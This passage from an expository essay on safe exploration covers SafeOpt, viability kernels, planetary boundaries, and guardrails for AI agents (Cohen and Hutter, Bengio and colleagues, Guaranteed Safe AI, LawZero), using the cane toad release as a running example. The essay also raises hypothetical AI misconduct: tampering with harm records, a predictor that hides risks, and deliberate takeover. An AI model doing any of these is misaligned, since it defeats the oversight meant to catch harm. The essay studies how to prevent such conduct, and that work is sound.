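2. Gaussian process. The program fits a probability distribution over curves to the results so far. For every action this gives a best estimate, μ(x), and a standard deviation, σ(x), which is small near actions already tried and large far from them.
3. Confidence band. The program draws a band around the estimate, μ(x) ± √β × σ(x). The number β has to be large enough that the true curve stays inside the band everywhere, in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. The program keeps only the overlap with earlier bands, so the band never widens.
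4. Limit on change. The user supplies L, the most that the outcome can change per unit of distance between two actions. The program certifies a new action if some certified action *x* has a lower edge, ℓ(x), high enough that ℓ(x) − L × distance ≥ h.
5. Expanders and maximizers. An expander is a certified action that would certify at least one new action if its result were as good as the band allows. A maximizer is a certified action that might still be the best, because its upper edge is at least as high as every certified action's lower edge. Among all of these, the program tries the one with the widest band, then returns to step 2.

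Suppose a water company wants to divert more of a river. It scores the health of the fish so that anything below 0 counts as harm, and it believes the score changes by at most 2 for each extra unit of water diverted. At the present diversion, the lower edge of the band is 0.9. Even if the score fell at that maximum rate, it would take 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.45 extra units to reach 0, so the program certifies every increase up to 0.45 units.

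If the upper edge at 0.45 is 1.4, a result that good would certify diversions up to 0.45 + 1.4 ÷ 2 = 1.15, which makes 0.45 an expander. It is also a maximizer, because 1.4 is more than 0.9. The company tries 0.45, and the result puts the lower edge there at 0.5. That allows another 0.25 units, so the certified region now reaches 0.70. If the lower edge at 0.70 turns out to be 0.1, the next step can be only 0.05, since the steps shrink as diversions get closer to causing harm.

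All of this depends on the assumption that the score falls by at most 2 per unit. If it can fall by 4, the first result justified going only as far as 0.225. At 0.45 the score could have been 0.9 − 4 × 0.45 = −0.9, so the company's first certified step could have done harm.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action SafeOpt tries is safe, and that after a finite number of trials it finds an action close to the best one it could safely reach. The guarantee is strong because it covers the learning period as well as the final answer. It requires a starting set that is actually safe, a correct L, random errors of limited size that average zero, and a known limit on how rough the curve is. The curve must also stay the same throughout, so trying one action must not change what the next one does.

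Two tests of SafeOpt used recorded data. The first used film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For one viewer, the search started from *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four suggestions all met the threshold, while the fourth suggestion from a method that ignored safety was a film the viewer disliked. The second test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, for which a bad setting is often painful. In both tests, SafeOpt explored much of the reachable region and rarely made an unsafe choice.

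### From quadrotors to phone networks

The first real robot tuned with SafeOpt was a small four-rotor drone. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned two numbers that determined how the drone corrected its position. Some of the 10,000 possible combinations were certain to cause a crash. Starting from a sluggish but stable setting, the program ran 30 five-second trials, found a much better setting and never fell below its performance threshold. A standard optimiser would have started with an unstable setting, because testing it would have provided the most information. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, credit this work with bringing safe optimisation to robotics. They reviewed 110 studies that tuned real hardware with Bayesian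 optimisation, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt.

*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, February 2026) applies a related method to a mobile-phone network whose signal processing runs on shared computers. Its safe region matches the set S defined earlier, if harm is defined as the network failing to meet its specification.

The program first observes the network without changing it. It uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which, to predict what would happen if an operator changed a setting. This avoids the mistake made by the visitor who compared cane farms with and without toads. The program then expands the safe region through trials, much as SafeOpt does.

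In a small simulation of servers that had to answer requests within 50 milliseconds, the program made about 6 unsafe interventions before its map settled. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward, each made more than 60,000. The comparison favours the program because the other two methods were designed to use as little computing power as possible, not to map a region. The researchers also never ran those two methods on the physical test network, where 60,000 trials would have taken over 250 hours. The safety standard was lenient, since a setting counted as safe if it had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the specification, and the target confidence in the map was also 80 per cent.

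Hammar and colleagues recorded the test network for 168 hours before intervening. For a setting that controlled when to move phones between cells, the records covered the whole range, and starting from them made learning about ten times as efficient. For processor allocations, the records covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores out of a range of 0.3 to 3, so they revealed little about the rest of the range and made little difference to learning.

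The causal graph had 220 variables and 367 links. Engineers could draw it because people had designed the network, but nobody has such a graph for a river basin.

### The smoothness bound

SafeOpt assumes an upper limit, B, on the curve's roughness, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm is larger for curves with bigger swings or sharper bends. SafeOpt uses B to set the width of the confidence band, so if B is too small, the band may not contain the true curve.

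Even with the right B, the original formula is hard to use. It sets β to 2B + 300γ × log³(t/δ), where *t* is the number of the round and γ measures how much *t* trials could reveal. In round 10, with δ at 1 per cent and γ at only 1, √β is more than 300. With a band of 300 standard deviations on each side, the method would certify almost nothing as safe.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every earlier implementation they knew of had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a band of 2 standard deviations and also dropped the limit on change. The drone's 30 safe trials are therefore evidence that the rule of thumb can work, but they do not test the theorem.

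To test the rule of thumb, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial curve whose norm they knew. With a band of 2 standard deviations, 2,862 runs included at least one unsafe action. With a newer, tighter formula and the correct norm, none did. With the same formula and a norm of 2.5, well below the true value, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although a δ of 1 per cent should have allowed only about 100.

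In a separate test on 100 curves, the 2-standard-deviation band failed to contain the curve in about 27 per cent of data sets on average. This failure rate varied widely between curves, with a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points. A rule of thumb's success on one system is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next.

The researchers knew the correct norm in these tests because they had made the curve themselves. For a real system, measurements alone give only a lower limit on the norm. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the smoothest curve through a finite set of points never has a larger norm than the true curve, which may bend sharply between those points. Guessing a high norm widens the band, and a very wide band can leave the program unable to certify anything new. Fiedler, Menn and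 Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of such methods while they rely on this norm.

Fiedler and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs only L and a limit on measurement error, E. If a trial of action *x* gives a measurement *y*, the program certifies any action close enough to *x* that y − E − L × distance ≥ h. For the water company, a measurement of 1.0 with an error of at most 0.1 would give the same lower bound as before, 0.9, and the same safe distance, 0.45 units. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose where to look, so errors in it cannot cause harm.

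This is an improvement because an engineer can sometimes work out L from physics, whereas nobody has an intuition for the norm. But if L is unknown, estimating it requires trials that must themselves be safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the system behaves.

### Estimating the bound from data

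Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) responded in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* with a way to estimate the norm during the search. After each trial, their program generates 1,000 random curves that fit the results so far and calculates the norm of each. It then sets B near the largest of these norms, discarding as many of the top values as the chosen confidence level allows. With more trials, the random curves differ less and the estimate tightens.

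The program underestimated the norm on only two of 200 artificial curves. In another test, the true norm was 5. SafeOpt took unsafe actions when given a norm of 1, and when given 25 it failed to find the best action in the time allowed. The new program found the best action and stayed safe. It also passed six simulated robot tasks and tuned a real balancing pendulum over 30 trials, none of which was unsafe.

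The guarantee assumes that the norms of the true curve and the random curves are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues admit that this is a prior on what nature is like. If real systems have sudden cliffs more often than the random curves do, the estimate will be too low, and tests on artificial curves cannot show whether real systems do. At the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees only about an 89 per cent chance that a whole run is safe, with 99 per cent confidence, which may be enough for a pendulum but not for a large-scale intervention.

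Wenzel and colleagues have since offered a firmer theoretical basis for estimating the norm, using how quickly an approximation improves as measurements become denser. Their method requires error-free measurements and safe access to the function from the start, so it cannot guide the first steps into a region whose safety is unknown. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves that a newer search method is safe at each round, but that method also needs a safe starting set.

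### Safe regions that are not connected

Even with perfect information, SafeOpt can only reach actions connected to its starting point by a chain of certified steps. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest reachable safe region as the result of repeating the expansion step indefinitely. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that a version of SafeOpt with several safety limits explores this region and goes no further.

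The best action may be in a different safe region from the one where the search starts. *BOATS* (2024), a study of how to control damaging sound waves in combustion, includes an example with two safe regions, one from 0.5 to 9 and the other from 12.5 to 15. SafeOpt started in the lower region and stayed safe, but it never found the best setting, which was 14.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that can discover and explore a safe region separate from the known one, in systems that people can interrupt. The program first learns from which states a backup controller can rescue a robot. It then tries settings that might be unsafe, monitors the robot, and switches to the backup before the robot leaves those states.

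The method needs enough warning to act and a backup that works. A plant operator who can shut a valve may have both, but someone who has released a breeding organism usually has no backup.

### Viability kernels

The rescuable states resemble a viability kernel, an idea from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's *Viability Theory* (1991). Let K be the set of acceptable states. Its viability kernel is

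Viab(K) = { x in K : some sequence of actions keeps the system in K from then on }

A state can be acceptable today and still lie outside the kernel if every available course of action eventually leads to harm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the kernel because it cannot stop in time.

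The same thing can happen over many years. Suppose a village needs at least 10 tonnes of fish a year from a stock that grows by 10 per cent a year, and the stock must never fall below 50 tonnes. At 100 tonnes, growth exactly replaces the catch, so the kernel is every stock of 100 tonnes or more. A stock of 90 tonnes meets both conditions now, but even if the village takes only the 10 tonnes it needs each year, the stock falls to 89 tonnes the next year, then to 87.9, and drops below 50 in the seventeenth year. A planner who checked only whether the present stock was above 50 tonnes would see nothing wrong for the first 16 years.

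A planner can compute a kernel by starting with all the acceptable states and repeatedly deleting any from which every action leads outside the remaining set, until no such states remain. This requires a model of how the system changes, and the computation grows quickly with the number of variables. If each variable has ten levels, six variables give a million states and twenty give 10²⁰. The result also depends on the model, so a cautious planner might keep only the states that are viable under every plausible model.

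*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies a similar idea to learning. Its program enters a new state only if the state is safe and there is a safe way back to states it already knows. This is stricter than viability, since a robot might survive indefinitely in a valley it cannot leave, but it protects against entering the valley and only then learning that there is no way out. Sui and colleagues deliberately left out cases where a system can get stuck. They note that earlier work on these cases needed far more complicated algorithms, was not guaranteed to converge, and sometimes found that no safe plan existed.

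Kernels correct a weakness in judging an intervention by its visible effects. Few lizards can have died in the first weeks after the toads were released. But if acceptable states are those where large lizards remain common along the northern rivers, Queensland had probably already left the kernel.

### Planetary boundaries

Experts have also drawn a safe region for the whole Earth without running trials. In "A safe operating space for humanity" (2009), the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for nine processes, including climate change, species loss, and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus from farms into water. They called these limits planetary boundaries.

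Their reasoning resembles safe exploration in two respects. Their starting set is the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly stable conditions in which farming and cities developed, because it is the only state of the planet known to support large societies. They also placed each boundary at the cautious end of a range of uncertainty, much as SafeOpt uses the lower edge of its band. The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, with a range that runs to 450 in later versions, and the air now contains more than 420.

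Katherine Richardson and colleagues reported in 2023 that people had crossed six of the nine boundaries. The *Planetary Health Check 2025*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, raised the count to seven by adding ocean acidification. Only the limits on ozone loss and airborne particles remained uncrossed.

Critics have questioned whether the boundaries correspond to anything in nature. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, argued in a 2012 review that six of the nine processes have no known global threshold. Using more farmland and fresh water, for instance, has mainly local effects, which include benefits as well as harm. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a similar case about biodiversity in 2018, warning that a boundary with no evidence behind it could lead to bad policy. William Schlesinger, a biogeochemist, had objected in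 2009 that a limit can encourage people to do damage right up to it.

Rockström and his co-authors replied to Montoya's group that a boundary marks where risk begins to rise, not a threshold, so crossing it does not mean that collapse is certain or close. This answers the charge that they had invented tipping points, but it makes the boundaries harder to test. A safe region in the sense used here needs a defined harm, a date and an acceptable probability, and the framework does not give all three for each boundary. Its count of seven is best read as the number of ways people have left familiar conditions. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how likely any particular disaster is.

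Separate limits can also miss dangerous combinations. Warming and deforestation each dry out a rainforest, so a level of clearing that is safe in a cool climate may be unsafe in a warm one. The framework acknowledges such interactions, but a list of nine limits cannot show how they shape the safe region.

### Slow effects and a single Earth

The drone's 30 trials took two and a half minutes in total. If each had been followed by a forty-year wait, as long as the one before the first survey of the cane toads' effects, they would have taken 1,200 years. If planners shorten the wait, they will certify as safe actions whose harm has not yet appeared, and each reassuring result will allow a larger step.

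Delay can also make the outcome more sensitive to the choice of action. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a quantity that is multiplied by the same number at every step. If one such quantity is multiplied by 0.9999 and another by 1.0001, they differ by only about 2 per cent after 100 steps. After 100,000 steps, the first has almost vanished and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. Breeding populations behave similarly, dying out if each adult leaves slightly fewer than one successor and spreading if each leaves slightly more. A value of L that is correct for next year's outcome may therefore be far too small for the outcome in fifty years, and a value large enough for fifty years may be too large to certify anything as safe.

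Natural variability also lengthens the wait. If the average temperature varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, measuring a cooling scheme's average effect with a standard error of 0.02°C would take 25 independent years at one setting, and rainfall in a single region usually varies much more.

Because there is only one Earth, trials also change the system they are meant to measure. A drone can start each flight from the same place, but ten years of spraying would change the climate in which later trials take place. In a second simulation, Hammar and colleagues let the load on their servers rise, which shrank the true safe region and changed its shape. Unsafe interventions rose from about 6 to about 20, and the program mapped a much smaller region. It adapted because it could keep making mistakes and learning from them. A laboratory that accepts a 1 per cent chance of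 an unsafe trial risks losing a drone it can replace, whereas an unsafe trial on the Earth could destroy a rainforest or a monsoon, which nobody can replace.

The method has a better chance with the smaller decisions inside a large project. A dam operator can change the flow a little, measure the oxygen and the fish downstream within weeks, and restore the old flow if either declines. The map still covers only what the operator measures. For the planet as a whole, researchers would have to run most of the trials in a smaller place or a simulator, and an action certified safe there is safe on Earth only if Earth responds the same way.

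## The case for trusting only what every plausible model calls safe

Several world models can fit the same records equally well and still disagree about an action nobody has tried. A planner who relies on the best-fitting model ignores the others, and one who averages them may let a wrong majority outweigh the correct model. A more cautious planner acts only if the worst prediction from any credible model is acceptable. SafeOpt applies a similar rule to a single curve, using the lower edge of its confidence band, whereas this planner is uncertain about which whole theory of the world is correct.

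*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and in a vote that member may lose. However, the highest risk predicted by any member is at least as high as the right member's prediction, so if even the most worried member finds an action acceptable, the true risk is acceptable too.

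### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns a prior probability to each of a large set of world models and updates these probabilities after every observation. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior and keeps the most probable ones, stopping as soon as they hold more than a share β (beta) of the total.
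2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the models it has kept.
3. It prefers the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.

Suppose three models of the cane toad release have posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected reward of releasing the toads is 0.9 under the first model, 0.1 under the second and 0 under the third. The expected reward of not releasing them is 0.4 under all three. An agent that averaged over the models would release the toads, because the average reward for doing so is about 0.82. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the two most probable models. The worst case for the release is then 0.1, which is below 0.4, so the agent does not release the toads. With β at 0.8, it would keep only the most probable model and release them.

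Because pessimism discourages trying anything new, the agent can defer to a mentor, such as a human expert. It samples a world model and a model of the mentor from their posteriors, then estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. In one of their examples, the agent does better than the mentor. The mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads always gives twice as much reward. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

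### Why the agent respects precedent

Their main safety result concerns any event, E, that has never happened before. If μ (mu) is the true world model and w(μ) is its prior, then

P(the agent itself never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c_E × w(μ))

The designers do not have to define E or even think of it. The proof uses a hypothetical model, μ_E, which makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number c_E is the prior of μ_E divided by the prior of the true model.

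- Until E happens, the two models predict every observation equally well. The twin's posterior therefore stays at c_E times the true model's posterior.
- The true model's posterior is unlikely to collapse. The chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k.
- If β is close enough to 1, the twin will therefore probably stay among the models the agent keeps, for as long as E has not happened.
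- Under the twin, a plan that causes E earns nothing from then on, so its worst case is zero. The agent chooses another plan with a worst case above zero or, if there isn't one, asks the mentor.

The twin is a false model, since the real world would keep producing some reward after E. It still protects people, because no observation before E can count against it.

The theorem requires the true model to be in the agent's set. It also requires that a computer can recognise E within certain limits of time and memory, so that the twin is in the set too.

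In practice β has to be extremely close to 1. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, their product is 1 in 100,000. To be 95 per cent sure that the agent will not cause E, the designers need 1 − β to be at most 0.05 ÷ 100,000, so β must be at least 0.9999995. For 99 per cent it must be at least 0.9999999. If β is 0.99999 or lower, the guaranteed probability is zero, so a seemingly cautious value such as 0.95 provides no guarantee.

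Two things make this less discouraging. One value of β simultaneously covers every event whose c_E is at least 0.001, because the only possible failure in each case is a collapse in the true model's posterior. The mentor can also make all the decisions at first, so that the agent learns before it acts. If this raises the true model's posterior to 0.5, a β of 0.999975 is enough for 95 per cent.

Learning more from the mentor does not change c_E, however. If the prior favours simple theories, c_E is smaller for events that take longer to describe. A long chain of effects, in which toads poison lizards that would have eaten beetles, would get much less weight than "a common animal disappears from a river". Avoiding the simple event also avoids the complicated one, so the designers may not need the longer description. But a broader description is more likely to cover something that has happened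 before, and the theorem does not protect against repeats.

It also does not protect against the mentor's mistakes. The Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, which released the cane toads in 1935, would have been the obvious mentor on cane beetles at the time.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply similar mathematics to a guardrail, a program that checks each action another system proposes and blocks it if the risk is too high. They prove two main results.

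Their Proposition 3.3 covers observations that are independent and come from one unchanging source, like repeated throws of the same die. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, then picks the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under the chosen theory. The proposition does not state how many observations are enough, so a planner cannot tell when the guarantee begins.

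Proposition 4.5 allows conditions to change and holds from the start. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps a running total of the posteriors. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the running total at that point. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every step for every action.

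Suppose three theories disagree about the harm an action would do.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm | Posterior ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.091 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The fourth column sums to about 0.028, which is the average probability of harm. B has the largest product, so the bound from Proposition 3.3 would be 0.2. Under Proposition 4.5, setting α to 0.05 keeps A and B and also gives a bound of 0.2. Lowering α to 0.005 keeps all three and raises the bound to 0.9.

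How much confidence these bounds deserve depends on the prior of the true theory. If that prior was 0.1 and α is 0.05, δ must be more than 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, so the confidence is just under 50 per cent. If α is 0.005, the confidence is just under 95 per cent. A planner who will accept a 5 per cent risk would go ahead based on the average, but not based on either bound. Only the second bound deserves much confidence, and it is so high that almost nobody would act on it.

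More data can lower the bound. If new observations are ten times less likely under C than under A and B, C's posterior falls to about 0.001, and even an α of 0.005 excludes it. The bound is then 0.2 at the higher level of confidence. This works only if the theories make different predictions about something people can observe before they act.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails in a ten-lever game of the kind researchers call a bandit. For each lever, the agent knows which of ten features are present. A hidden list determines which features count towards the reward, and a lever's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. The agent starts by treating all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely.

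If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was close to the average reward of the best lever, so the best levers were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted up to 25 pulls. A guardrail blocked any pull whose estimated chance of explosion exceeded a limit.

Over 10,000 episodes, the performance of the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected very few, and the agent died often. The extra risk raised reward up to a point, but at the loosest limit early deaths began to reduce it. With α in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. This is weak support for using the worst case instead of the average, at least in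 a game where the true theory is always on the list and the priors are exactly right.

A second test checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proposition guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but this was because of the less dangerous pulls. For pulls with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low, so a guardrail can be right most of the time and still fail on the most dangerous actions.

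Even with a guardrail that had access to the hidden list, deaths were still common when it allowed pulls with up to a 10 per cent risk. Twenty-five pulls at 10 per cent each give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

The paper also considers how people record harm. One theory might predict actual harm, and another only the harm that people will notice and write down. While the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well, so no amount of data favours the one that matters, which is the one that predicts actual harm. Both stay on the list if α is small enough, so an agent that treats tampering with the records as harmful could avoid even the first instance of it.

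### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building this kind of reasoning into a system with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects of an AI system are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

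They argue that testing alone cannot give this assurance, because a test shows how a system behaves only in conditions like those of the test. Engineering theory can do better. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory has since cut failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

The world model may be a single model, a set or a probability distribution. Where behaviour is too complicated to predict, as with people, the model can list many things a person might do without giving them probabilities, and the verifier must check every one. This applies the worst-case rule only where it is needed. The definition also requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overstate them.

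Their examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. In the climate example, an AI agent would generate plans for altering the climate, and the verifier would check them against a model of how the climate responds to different interventions. The specification would require a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. The climate example remains a goal, and they do not explain how to define a healthy ecosystem mathematically.

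### Criticisms of modelling the open world

The software-testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what might go wrong.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* develops the objection with examples. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool to prove that certain bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

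Dickson argues that living things are much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions, and years of work at Google had mapped about one-millionth of a human brain.

A reader of the essay replied that the proposal requires only a proof that a DNA-making machine cannot produce certain known pathogens, not a proof that a piece of DNA is harmless to a human body. This answers Dickson's example, but it substitutes a narrower question, since a list of known pathogens does not cover a harm that nobody has thought of. Supporters also point out that engineers can design a machine so that its safety is easy to prove, but this does not help with a system nobody designed, such as the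 Amazon.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they give three replies. One is that the model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose a model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong on any one day. A plan that is certainly safe according to the model then has at least a 69 per cent chance of being safe for a year (0.999³⁶⁵), but over ten years that lower bound falls below 3 per cent. Accounting for uncertainty in this way is useful, but it shows how quickly a guarantee weakens over time.

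They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be right about deliberate takeovers, but accidental harm can be done with a very poor model, as Queensland's officials did.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model lets outsiders see and challenge them. If the Bureau had been required to write down why the toads would not harm wildlife, the gap in its reasoning might have been obvious. They also recommend monitoring a system for signs that its model is wrong, switching to a backup if such signs appear, and approving the system only for a limited time. The backup raises the same problem as in GoSafe, because there is usually nothing to switch to after an organism has been released.

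### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that powerful AI could be useful in safety-critical work while a "gatekeeper" checked its actions against a mathematical model. The hope was to persuade other countries to require such gatekeepers.

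In November 2025 the programme changed course, shortly before applications closed for a large grant to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce would soon exist anyway, and that the programme would probably not have chosen a winner. It decided to spend more on mathematical modelling and proof tools that any AI could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and other infrastructure.

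*Safeguarded AI* by Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, describes the programme's state in May 2026. The programme had moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the tools, and was due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann writes that it also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, where an earlier American project showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks on a helicopter's systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also describes a project on medicine supply chains, for which researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

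The official reasons do not include a failure to model the open world. Even so, the programme has moved towards software, where the critics accept that proofs work. Climate and ecological modelling remain possible applications, but Ammann expects that they may require checking models for consistency instead of correctness, which would not necessarily reveal an omission such as the toad's poison.

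### An AI that only predicts

LawZero, a Montreal research organisation, is working on the predictions a guardrail would need. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that would estimate the probability of statements about the world without goals of its own. Its training data would record most text as something somebody said, so that the system would learn to explain claims instead of repeating them. Training would not reward it for the effects of its answers. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, a guardrail would compare the predicted probability of harm with the probability if the system did nothing.

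In the example with theories A, B and C, the average risk of 0.028 corresponds to odds of about 1 to 35. If the risk from doing nothing is 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999, acting multiplies the odds by about 29. The guardrail would block the action if that factor exceeded its limit. Comparing the action with doing nothing answers the earlier worry that inaction can also cause harm. But the comparison uses the average over theories, so it gives less protection than using the worst case. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests restoring that protection by having the predictor give a range of probabilities and the guardrail use the upper end to decide whether to act, abstain or refer the decision to somebody else.

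The main theorem in the LawZero paper addresses a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides risks. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because hiding a serious risk would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors. They have not measured R or C, and their paper sets out requirements for labelling the training data but doesn't give a finished method.

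The theorem also compares the predictor with the best conclusion that can be drawn from the available data, and that conclusion may be wrong. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and it excludes honest mistakes that come from having too little information. An honest predictor trained on everything the Bureau knew in 1935 could have made the Bureau's mistake.

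*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) argues that a version of Merton's self-defeating prediction is a problem for AI systems that answer questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would treat announcing a prediction as an action and predict its effects. If several different predictions would each come true if announced, the program around the predictor would choose among them by published criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm.

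### If the true model is missing

The bounds from Cohen and Hutter and from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues assume that the true theory is on the list. Cohen and Hutter can make this almost certain by including every model a computer could run. But nobody can calculate with such a list, and they do not offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent. Any usable list is much shorter, and every theory on it is probably wrong in some way.

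If the true theory is not on the list and the observations come from one unchanging source, the posterior settles on the listed theories that best predict the data. Those theories may be no help in predicting a harm that nobody has been recording. Suppose Queensland had considered ten theories about toads and beetles, none of which included poison. Thousands of observations in the cane fields would have identified the theory that best predicted beetle numbers. But all ten would still have assigned a probability near zero to the death of the lizards, so the worst-case estimate across them would also have been near zero.

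The list needs at least one credible theory that does not understate the risk of the action in question. That theory can be wrong about other things, so the list does not strictly need the true one. Cohen and Hutter's false twin meets this requirement. A planner could give every theory a twin that agrees with it about the past but predicts disaster if people take the new action. This would cover the toad's poison even if no one had thought of it.

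But the planner has to decide how much weight the twins should get. If each has a thousandth of its partner's prior, an α of 0.01 excludes them all and new actions can go ahead. An α of 0.0001 keeps the twin of any leading theory, and the guardrail blocks everything new. Data gathered before the action cannot determine the right weight, because each twin predicts the same data as its partner. The planner could give more weight to disasters with a plausible mechanism but, as with Steel's precautionary rule, that gives little protection against disasters whose mechanisms nobody has imagined.

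### If caution blocks everything

The bandit test showed that a very cautious guardrail can make an agent almost useless. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which always assuming the worst did more harm than good. Their remedy is the mentor, who can demonstrate that an action is safe when the agent would never have tried it. They prove that the agent catches up with the mentor in the long run, but not how soon. The mentor also has to know what to do, and nobody has that experience with an intervention such as cooling the planet.

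In the bandit game, the episode ended harmlessly when the guardrail rejected every lever. People cannot stop the climate in the same way, so a planner has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting. Different cautious ways of comparing them can give opposite answers. Suppose two models give these chances of disaster.

| Model | Do nothing | Spray particles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
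| 2 | 2% | 20% |

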